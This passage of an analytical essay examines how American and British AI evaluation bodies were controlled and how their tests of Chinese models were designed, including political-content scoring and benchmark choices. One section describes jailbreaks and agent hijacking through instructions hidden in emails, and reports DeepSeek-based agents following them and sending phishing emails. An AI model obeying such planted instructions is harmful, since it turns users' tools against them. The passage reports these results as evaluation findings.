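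National security was the administration's general reason for tightening its control. The concern is serious because models such as Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, and attackers can use a public ranking to choose a model. That justifies withholding some details or some reports, but hardly justifies stopping all of them. The Wall Street Journal's sources also gave a less flattering reason, that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model testing. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

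Critics told the Associated Press that they feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The June dispute only partly supports that fear. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted testing to give more weight to security, and OpenAI was urging officials to preserve CAISI's power. Among the president's advisers, the investor David Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow the industry down, no matter who ran the tests.

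#### What the centre published after June

The halt was neither complete nor permanent. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 8 July and released the assessment on 17 July, more than a month after the reported instruction. The full document, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), has only the 8 July date on its cover but gives the company's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it on or after that day. Updating the market value is harmless, but a reader who relied on the cover date would not know that the text had changed during the nine days in which officials could have reviewed it.

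A second report followed within days. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents joint British and American tests of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Park (2026), in *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, the report came out four days before the planned release of the model's weights on 27 July, which would be 23 July. Fall had confirmed his resignation three days earlier, so the loss of a director did not stop publication either. The British involvement may have helped, because a report is harder to shelve when another government has a copy.

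By late November, the centre's page listed no model assessment later than these two, and the GLM-5.2 report was still the latest news there. On 24 November the centre published draft guidance on methods, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for public comment until 22 February. "Uplift" is the extra ability that a person gains from using a model, for instance in making a weapon. The guidance does not assess any company's product. The Associated Press statement of 8 November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" was too broad for the whole period since June, but it seems fair for model assessments after July.

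In practice, the halt affected American and foreign models differently. The Wall Street Journal described the instruction as covering model assessments in general, but both assessments published afterwards were about Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report did include some results for American models, because CAISI used several for comparison. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Officials evidently did not consider such figures too sensitive to publish.

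The June instruction does not fully explain the preference for foreign subjects in published reports, which seems to have begun before the halt. CAISI had already evaluated Chinese models in its DeepSeek V4 Pro report and in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Under Biden, by contrast, the American institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Some of the preference has an innocent explanation, since CAISI needs a company's agreement to test an unreleased American model but not an open-weight Chinese one. The instruction is not public, and officials may have exempted Chinese models, lifted the halt for a few weeks, or approved the two reports one at a time.

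Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. On the 13th, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in a letter to the Commerce Department that results "are no longer being published". The same letter cites the Kimi K3 assessment, so he cannot have meant that CAISI had published nothing since June. His complaint follows a sentence about models' ability to manipulate their outputs, so he may have been referring only to results on that subject. CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation covered censorship, but the GLM-5.2 report has no section on it.

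### How officials used the results

Controlling publication matters less if decision-makers still read the test results and act on them. The clearest case offers little reassurance that they do. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models. According to MeriTalk, the order covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. CAISI, which is part of the same department, seems to have tested one of the models only days earlier.

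Seven officials took part in the first discussions, including Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross, according to a Politico list cited by Transformer. None of them worked at CAISI. Fall was briefed on what the model could do and held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. But Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while another White House official pushed for terms more favourable to industry. The restrictions are well established, but the claim that the test results had little influence is Transformer's own judgement, based partly on other outlets' reporting about who took part.

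A government can disregard a test result without interfering in the evaluation, because the finding stays intact. It may restrict a model despite a reassuring result if it thinks a mistake would be catastrophic, or allow one despite a worrying result if it thinks the benefits are worth the risk. But CAISI published no assessment of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 with the order, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had followed its advice, overruled it or never asked for it.

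Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August that a "black-box" process would make American models look unreliable and push customers towards Chinese ones, according to MeriTalk. They also mentioned OpenAI, which had limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. The June order asks companies to submit advanced models voluntarily for government testing up to 30 days before they release them to other partners. By August the White House had a framework for this testing, but it had not revealed the contents or said when companies would begin to use it. According to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026), the framework was still unpublished on 6 October, and two Democratic senators wanted to know how much influence the industry had over it. The questions are fair, although they all come from the opposition party, which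 had elections to fight in November.

The companies' own arrangements may also leave the centre with less to do. Under the voluntary accord they signed with Trump in September, an external firm audits each company's controls. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from early December, says the companies promised to hire these auditors by the end of the year and want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights nonprofit, had already asked in the Associated Press story what role government testing plays if companies hire evaluators themselves. Auditors hired this way are independent of the White House but depend on the companies that select and pay them.

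### The British institute under similar control

UK AISI has no more legal protection than its American counterpart, and ministers have also changed its mandate. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Within about a month of each other, a Labour minister and a Republican administration moved their evaluators away from questions of fairness. The international group of testing offices has also dropped "safety" from its name, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

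The British institute's leaders are also well connected in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer treats these links as a source of influence, and they probably are. They show that access to a head of government doesn't have to silence an evaluator, although an adviser in London who wants to stay in favour has the same reason to be tactful as one in Washington.

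The difference is that UK AISI kept publishing. It reported on Mythos in April 2026 and on Kimi K3 in July, and in October it issued technical guidance on gaps in how evaluators test the most advanced models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). In December it announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved the hardest cyberattack test it had yet built. According to The Jakarta Post, the test simulated the network of a company with sensitive research. Staff had spent five months designing, building and securing it, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in a little over five hours without human help. The institute admitted that the speed of progress had surprised it. It also noted as limits that the test had no human defenders and that the usual safeguards were switched off.

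These results named an American company's products and were unwelcome to anyone hoping that the models were less dangerous. They are a weaker test of the institute's independence from British ministers, because they supported what Prime Minister Andy Burnham had said the day before, that AI had reached a "tipping point" and models were advancing much faster than anyone had expected. A harder test would be a report that embarrassed the government, for example by finding serious flaws in a model that it had just bought for the health service. UK AISI keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot know whether ministers have ever stopped such a report. The institute has published steadily under a minister, which the American centre did not manage in 2026, but that doesn't show that the minister lacks the power to stop publication.

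### Control over the centre and changes to its findings

There is no reasonable doubt that the Trump administration controlled the American centre. Official documents show the changes to its name and duties, and the turnover of directors is a matter of record. The reported instructions on publishing rest on unnamed sources, but the gap in published model assessments after July makes them more credible. The gap does not support the same sources' claims about the motives of Cairncross and his allies, because it could have several causes.

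Proof that someone altered a finding might be an earlier draft with a different conclusion, a message telling staff to change a score, or a named scientist who says it happened. No published account of the centre includes such proof. In the Associated Press story, altered findings appear only as something critics fear. The GLM-5.2 report, which came out during the period of tightest control, credits the Chinese model with some strengths, such as better resistance to hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. This is mild evidence against crude rewriting, though an official making subtler changes could have left such passages alone.

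The June halt falls between the two. Nobody is known to have altered a finding, but blocking publication can also be interference. The halt came with a reason of sorts, "while we implement the order", but outsiders could hardly review it because it reached the public through unnamed sources, with no end date and no list of the reports affected. If the Wall Street Journal's account is accurate, the halt probably was interference, though the two July assessments show that it was not complete. It is not known whether the halt held back a finding that somebody in the White House disliked, and that won't change until CAISSI releases its unpublished assessments of American models.

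## When the test itself measures political content

Whether a model can break into a simulated network doesn't depend on what evaluators think of the company that built it. But before they test its answers about Taiwan, somebody must write down which answers are acceptable. That person's politics can affect the score even if the staff follow the method exactly and publish everything. An official who can set those criteria therefore has no need to change the report afterwards.

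Governments now use political criteria in at least three ways. China checks the political content of chatbots before the public may use them. American agencies may buy only language models that comply with a presidential order against "woke AI". CAISI has scored Chinese models on how often they repeat what it calls "CCP narratives" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party).

### China's pass mark

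Before launching a chatbot in China, a company must complete a security assessment based on interim measures from 2023. The measures ban content that incites people to subvert state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity, as well as content that most governments worry about, such as terrorism and ethnic hatred. According to *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, China's rules also require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and give the authorities access to training data and model parameters.

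A rule against content that "harms the country's image" is too vague to test, so China's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical requirements in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document of February 2024. It lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of socialist core values, and the rest concern discrimination, commercial misconduct, other people's rights, and reliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each risk in the values and discrimination groups. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

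The document also sets limits on refusals. The company must collect at least 500 questions that the model should decline and at least 500 that it should answer, the latter on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes. The model must decline 95% of a sample from the first set and no more than 5% of a sample from the second. A company therefore can't pass by training its model to refuse political questions, and has to teach it acceptable answers instead.

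With 1,000 questions, the margin of error near the pass mark is only about 2 percentage points, so how assessors mark the answers matters more than luck. Suppose they accept 910 of a model's answers, and it passes with 91%. If they decide the next day that 20 of those answers are too kind to a minister who has just fallen from favour, the same answers score 89% and the model fails.

The company carries out this assessment itself or hires an outside firm, and the regulator then does its own checks. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were asking companies' models batches of questions, many of them about political sensitivities and President Xi Jinping. Companies know the categories and the pass mark, but the regulator doesn't publish its questions, so the safest approach for companies is to be stricter than the written rules.

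The scheme became more permanent in November 2025, when a national standard based on the 2024 document took effect and kept its basic design. Remler adds that a Chinese safety framework of 2025 counts "challenges to existing social order" as a safety risk. He concludes that the whole system is an instrument of political control and isn't about safety in the Western sense. That is hard to dispute for the questions on core values, because an accurate answer can fail, but it goes too far for the whole standard, which also covers racial discrimination and trade secrets.

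### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* in July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, and does not restrict sales to other customers. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

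Some of the complaints behind the order concern plain errors, such as an image generator changing the race or sex of popes and the American Founding Fathers. But the order also lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it associates with DEI. Researchers study both with data and disagree about the size of the effects. A model's accurate summary of this research would satisfy the order's demand for truth, but an official could still object to it as dogma.

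The White House budget office issued guidance on the order in December 2025. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts. They must also ask vendors for basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance contains no official questions, reference answers or pass mark, and each agency judges compliance for itself, largely from the vendor's paperwork. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the terms, the order makes the vendor liable for the cost of removing the model.

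This is much lighter than the Chinese assessment, and there is no exam for a vendor to pass or fail. A company with large federal contracts may therefore train its model towards whatever it thinks the administration wants to hear. As with the study that NIST reportedly shelved, there would be no instruction for an outsider to find.

### Whether anyone can measure neutrality

Many early studies measured models' politics by giving them political questionnaires written for people. Röttger and colleagues examined this method in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), using a popular online test that asks people to agree or disagree with statements. Models often answered differently when they could write freely than when they had to choose a fixed option, and small changes in the prompt also shifted the results. A score from such a questionnaire may therefore depend as much on the prompt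 as on the model.

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), more than 10,000 Americans judged the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On most questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models, and Republicans saw a stronger one. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant. The method needs no official reference answer, and the results show that raters of different politics sometimes agree. However, it measures what Americans perceive. An answer that follows the evidence on climate change may look slanted to many of them, and the middle of American opinion differs from that in France or India.

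Developers have also tested for even-handedness. In November 2025 Anthropic described a method that gives a model paired requests, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it, and checks whether the two responses show the same effort and quality. Nobody has to decide which side is right, but somebody still has to choose the topics, because equal treatment is a mistake where one side has its facts wrong, as with the claim that vaccines cause autism. The grader was another language model, also made by Anthropic.

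The main dispute is whether there is any neutrality to measure. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Fisher and colleagues argue that neutrality can't be achieved, though it can be approximated. Any answer to a political question leaves out some facts and puts others first, and people with different values will disagree about the selection. Refusing to answer isn't neutral either, since silence usually favours those who benefit from the status quo.

 

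The two positions are compatible if every neutrality score is reported with the standard used to measure it. Researchers can measure how slanted an answer looks to a particular population, or how evenly a model treats a particular set of paired requests. Neither result shows that a model is neutral in general. In its guidance, the budget office asks vendors for neutrality without choosing a standard, so two agencies could both follow the guidance and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

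### CAISI's measure of "CCP narratives"

CAISI built a test that scores models on political content. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for evaluating Chinese models' alignment with state narratives, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. Under the same plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation from its framework for managing AI risks. Politicians therefore chose whose political claims the government would test for.

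The first results came out in September 2025, in a report on the Chinese company DeepSeek that also covered capability, cost and security. CAISI asked 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. It scored the answers using "narrative flags", which mark party talking points that might appear in an answer. CAISI later defined the score as the average percentage of a question's talking points that a model's answer aligns with. If a question has four talking points and the answer repeats one, it scores 25%.

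NIST announced that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" narratives as the American reference models. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, puts the figure for one of them, V3.1, at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. These percentages are compatible with the ratio but give a different impression, since the gap in English was only two or three percentage points. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported four times as many misleading "responses", which is a different quantity because one response can contain several narratives.

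It is less clear who decided what counted as a misleading narrative. NIST says CAISI built private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies, but it doesn't name who wrote the political questions. The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows* reports that a memo Reuters had seen earlier described State and Commerce Department officials giving Chinese models standard lists of questions in both languages and scoring the answers. Outsource Accelerator's *U.S. raises concerns over ideological bias in Chinese AI models*, a summary of the same story, adds that officials graded whether the models were willing to engage and whether they echoed the party line. CAISI's test may have grown out of this work, but the resemblance doesn't prove it. If diplomats did decide what counted as misleading, they brought knowledge of Chinese propaganda and also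 a professional interest in opposing it.

In December 2025, CAISI published results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. When prompted in Chinese, the model aligned with about 26% of the talking points, much like DeepSeek's R1-0528, but it aligned with only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The difference between languages is consistent with the developer having had to pass an assessment in Chinese, though the training data could also explain it. CAISI had expanded the questions and flags since September and warned readers not to compare the new scores directly with the old ones. Kimi's 26% therefore doesn't mean it is twice as compliant as DeepSeek V3.1, which scored 12% on the earlier test.

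CAISI also changed its description of the measure. In September it called the narratives "inaccurate and misleading", while in December it said a higher score meant that a model was "more censored". These are different faults, because a talking point can be true, and a heavily censored model may refuse to answer rather than repeat one. CAISI doesn't seem to have released the full set of questions and flags, so outsiders can't tell how many flags mark falsehoods and how many mark only opinions that Beijing holds.

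CAISI's later published work does not include this measure. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five domains, including cyber and mathematics, none of them political. Its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also lack a political score. Because the last model CAISI scored on this measure dates from November 2025, its scores offer little support for Remler's June 2026 claim that ideological alignment with the party "is deepening with every new model".

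### How the reference answer changes the score

A test's results can depend heavily on its flags. Suppose a test has 20 flags, of which 12 mark checkable falsehoods and 8 mark claims about disputed matters, such as whether Taiwan belongs to China.

| Type of flag | Number of flags | Chinese model repeats | American model repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable falsehood | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Disputed claim | 8 | 6 | 1 |
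| All flags | 20 | 8 (40%) | 2 (10%) |

On all 20 flags, the Chinese model repeats four times as many narratives as the American one. If the evaluators drop the disputed claims, the scores become 2 out of 12 (about 17%) and 1 out of 12 (about 8%), and the ratio falls to two, even though the models' answers are the same. If officials in Beijing wrote the reference answers, they would count the disputed claims as correct, and the American model would lose marks for leaving them out.

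Taiwan's status is an example. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) counts "Taiwan is a part of China" among the false claims that five Chinese chatbots repeated. The claim is Beijing's position, and Taiwan has its own elected government. But Taiwan's sovereignty is a legal and political question, and the American government takes no position on it. An audit can fairly record that a model presents one side's claim as settled, but marking the claim false, as if it were a wrong date, goes further than the evidence.

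Other audits produced very different figures because they counted different things. The testing company Promptfoo asked DeepSeek 1,156 questions and found that it rejected 85% of those on sensitive subjects such as Taiwanese independence and Xi Jinping, according to The Washington Times (2025). A US House committee reported that DeepSeek altered or suppressed "up to 85%" of responses, in the words of Taipei Times (2025). Readers could easily take this to mean all of DeepSeek's answers, most of which have nothing to do with China. Results also depend on which product is tested. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own computers, whereas the committee described automated filtering, which a company can add to its online service without changing the weights.

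The language of the questions also changes the result. CEPA, a think tank on European security, describes an audit of six models with seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points. The Internet Governance Project got DeepSeek R1 to criticise Beijing sharply in Korean.

A count of talking points can also miss omissions. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* reports that DeepSeek, when asked whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticised China, gave a polished statement about good relations and mentioned no criticism. Western models gave specific examples. An answer like DeepSeek's might mislead the person who asked even if every sentence in it is true.

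### Are the three tests equivalent?

A critic of all three schemes might say that each government rewards models for agreeing with it and calls that agreement safety, neutrality or accuracy. Asking the same four questions about each scheme shows where this criticism is fair.

| Question | China's content assessment | US order on federal purchases | CAISI's "CCP narratives" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criterion public? | Yes, as broad categories with pass marks | Yes, as two broad principles | In part: the scoring rule, but apparently not all the flags |
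| Are the test questions public? | No | No official questions exist | Apparently not |
| Would raters of different politics agree? | Rarely on core values | On plain errors, but not on "dogma" | On checkable facts, but not on disputed claims |
| Do domestic models take the same test? | Yes, they are its main subject | Yes, American vendors must comply | Yes, but only on Chinese narratives |

American models also took CAISI's test, but there is little reason to expect them to repeat Beijing's line, so their low scores in the last row are almost no evidence of their honesty on other subjects. A matching test for American models would include false or disputed claims that Washington favours. Academic work can have the same gap. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares DeepSeek-R1 with an OpenAI model for Chinese-state propaganda and "Anti-US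 framing" in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. Some criticism of the United States is accurate, and a researcher in Beijing could just as easily count criticism of China as bias.

The consequences also differ. A chatbot that fails in China can't legally reach the public, a vendor that fails under the American order loses federal customers, and a model that scores badly with CAISI gets bad publicity. But the most important difference is whether a model can fail for a true answer. Soldiers killed civilians in Beijing in June 1989, and witnesses, hospital staff and foreign diplomats left evidence of it. A model that denies the killings is wrong, whoever wrote the reference answer. Under the Chinese assessment, a model that plainly states that they happened risks failing because the statement is politically unacceptable, whatever the evidence. Checking a model for factual errors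 is therefore different from enforcing a doctrine, even when the government doing the checking has a political motive.

That defence covers only the items that people outside the government can check, which excludes a flag on Taiwan's sovereignty or a procurement officer's view that a summary of research on racism is dogma. CAISI also can't fully rely on it while the flags stay private, because readers have to take its word that the narratives are inaccurate. CAISI could keep most of the questions secret and still release a random sample with the evidence for each flag. Raters from several countries and parties could then mark the same answers. The score would measure accuracy where the raters agree, and CAISI could report the disputed claims separately as agreement with Beijing.

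## The American assessments of Chinese models: what the design choices did

By July 2026 CAISI had published at least five assessments of Chinese models, and the best American models came out ahead in each, which suited the Commerce Department. Nothing in the published record suggests that anyone invented a score. But CAISI's staff had to choose benchmarks, reference models and a way to summarize the results, and other equally sound choices would have produced a smaller American lead or a different conclusion about price. The published numbers are detailed enough to show how much some of these choices affected the results, whatever the reasons for them.

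### The DeepSeek report of September 2025

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST reported that the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost every benchmark. The gaps were widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model cost 35% less than V3.1 on average for similar performance.

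The security results were worse for DeepSeek. A jailbreak is a trick, usually a specially worded prompt, that gets a model to ignore its safety training. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on leading American models. In one set of these tests, according to Daily Security Review, V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading American model never did.

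NIST published these results with a statement from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. He said, "The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST's text was more careful, saying that the shortcomings "may pose a risk", and Daily Security Review reports that the researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested. Lutnick was free to give his opinion of relying on foreign AI, but he presented "dominates", his own word, as a finding by CAISI's staff. MeriTalk repeated it as a finding in its headline, *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

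The word fits some benchmarks better than others. In December 2025 CAISI published a table with scores on eight benchmarks for all the models in the September report except GPT-5-mini. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 73.5% and V3.1 solved 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, V3.1 was about one percentage point behind the best American model. The "over 20%" for software is a relative difference. Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, a gap of 12 percentage points, which means Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks.

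The headline result also depends on the reference model. Anyone can download gpt-oss or DeepSeek's V3.1, and V3.1 scored higher on six of the eight benchmarks, losing only on the two hacking tests. If CAISI had compared DeepSeek with gpt-oss alone, the headline would have been that China leads in open-weight models. CAISI tested gpt-oss and published the scores, so it did not hide this. Comparing the best model from each side is a sensible way to find out who is ahead, but for a hospital that must run a model on its own computers, gpt-oss is the more useful comparison.

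The December table came from CAISI's assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. That description is fair for most rows, but it understates a gain of 14 points on one hacking test. Kimi also beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests, 93.1% to 91.8%.

The security figures also reflect CAISI's decision to test DeepSeek's downloaded weights instead of its online service. CAISI explained in its later report on GLM-5.2 that it tested the safeguards of American models with the companies' filters switched on, because customers get them that way, and added no filters to the Chinese models, because people who host a model themselves get none. These are the right conditions for a business deciding whether to host DeepSeek, but the results are much less informative about DeepSeek's own app.

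### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best available American models. The published scores cover nine benchmarks in five domains.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (estimated) | 46% | 71% | 32% |
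| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% | 73% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% | 41% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46% | 63% | 79% | no result |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
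| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% | 92% |
| All | Ability score | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

V4 scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, yet its overall ability score is about 200 points lower. It led by only one to five points on those four, but trailed by 14 to 17 points on three others, which involved hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond), rewriting software tools in another programming language (PortBench) and abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2).

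DeepSeek's own technical report had not included any of those three. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's figures put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's figures put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek and CAISI had each chosen their own benchmarks, and each got results more favorable to their own country's models.

### From scores to months

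To combine the results into one ability score, CAISI used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams whose questions differ in difficulty. A common form gives the probability that a model solves a task as

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI used the simplest version, the one-parameter model, in which a is 1 for every task. In that version, a model has a 73% chance if its ability exceeds the difficulty by 1, and an 88% chance if it exceeds it by 2.

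CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including several not in the published table, by finding the values that best fitted the pattern of successes and failures. It gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Among the published benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2 is the only one in its domain, so it counts three times as much as each mathematics test.

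CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4, so its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance and Opus 4.6 a 76% chance.

The last step converts the gap in points into months. CAISI plotted each model's ability against its release date and drew a straight trend line through each country's frontier models. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI defined frontier models as those more capable than any earlier model from the same country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have reached now. Matching V4 to a single model, GPT-5, gives much the same lag. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and V4 on 24 April 2026,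 eight and a half months later.

The statistical error in V4's score matters little. If GPT-5's ability was about 800, the American frontier rose some 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month, so V4's margin of 28 points either way equals about half a month of progress. The choice of benchmarks can matter far more, as an invented example shows. The example uses plain averages, which are close enough because in the one-parameter model a higher weighted total always means a higher ability when every model takes the same tasks.

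| Invented model | Release month | Test A | Test B | Test C | Average | Average without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 1 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| American 2 | 4 | 86 | 50 | 44 | 60 | 68 |
| American 3 | 8 | 92 | 60 | 58 | 70 | 76 |
| Chinese | 9 | 90 | 50 | 25 | 55 | 70 |

The Chinese model averages 55 across all three tests, a level American models passed in about month 2, so it is seven months behind. Dropping test C changes no answers, but it raises the Chinese model's average to 70, which American models passed in about month 5, and cuts the lag to four months. Dropping test A instead increases the lag to about eight months.

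The real table is similarly sensitive. With CAISI's weights, V4 averages 63.1 on the nine published benchmarks and Opus 4.6 averages 70.7. Without the two held-out tests, the averages are 71.1 and 75.0, so those tests account for about half of the gap.

Dropping them wouldn't necessarily halve the lag in months, because American models' scores have risen much faster on some tests, such as ARC-AGI-2, than on others. A reader of *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong by the people who run a private benchmark called WeirdML, asked how it would treat a V4 score of 40% or 52% on ARC-AGI-2. One of the WeirdML team agreed that V4 would be about five months behind at the highest levels it reached. So a test on which V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 17 points may give a shorter lag than eight months, and removing it might even lengthen the overall lag. An outsider would need GPT-5's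 scores on the same benchmarks to settle this, but CAISI's published table doesn't include GPT-5.

### What DeepSeek costs

CAISI also compared V4's price with that of one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. It was the only one of several candidates left after CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the small chunk of text by which companies charge). V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI left out PortBench, because its method could not handle that test's scoring, and ARC-AGI-2, because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run.

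The filter makes sense for a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model. GPT-5.4 mini was also a fair match in ability, since its margin of error overlaps with V4's. But excluding expensive American models from a price comparison removes every case in which DeepSeek would look far cheaper.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, did the reverse. It compared V4 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had performed about as well on its hacking tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 cost $0.28, roughly a 45th as much. Part of the difference probably comes from later price cuts. UK AISI listed the cost of a 100-million-token run on V4 as $1.19, but even at the lowest price CAISI had listed in May, that many tokens would have cost $1.45. Most of the difference comes from using Opus 4.5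 as the reference model. The much cheaper GPT-5.4 mini scored the same as V4 on CAISI's own hacking test, so UK AISI's comparison favors DeepSeek about as much as CAISI's filter disadvantages it.

CAISI's price results have not always favoured the American side. In 2025 NIST announced that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", although CAISI had compared their cost with that of a single smaller American model. In 2026 CAISI used a similar method, got the opposite result, and listed it among its key findings.

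### Other estimates of the gap

The British and American offices agree more closely than their headlines suggest. UK AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose weights developers keep private, in hacking. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On short hacking tasks, it found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, a model about four months older. CAISI used different tests and also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking. It rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model about six months older.

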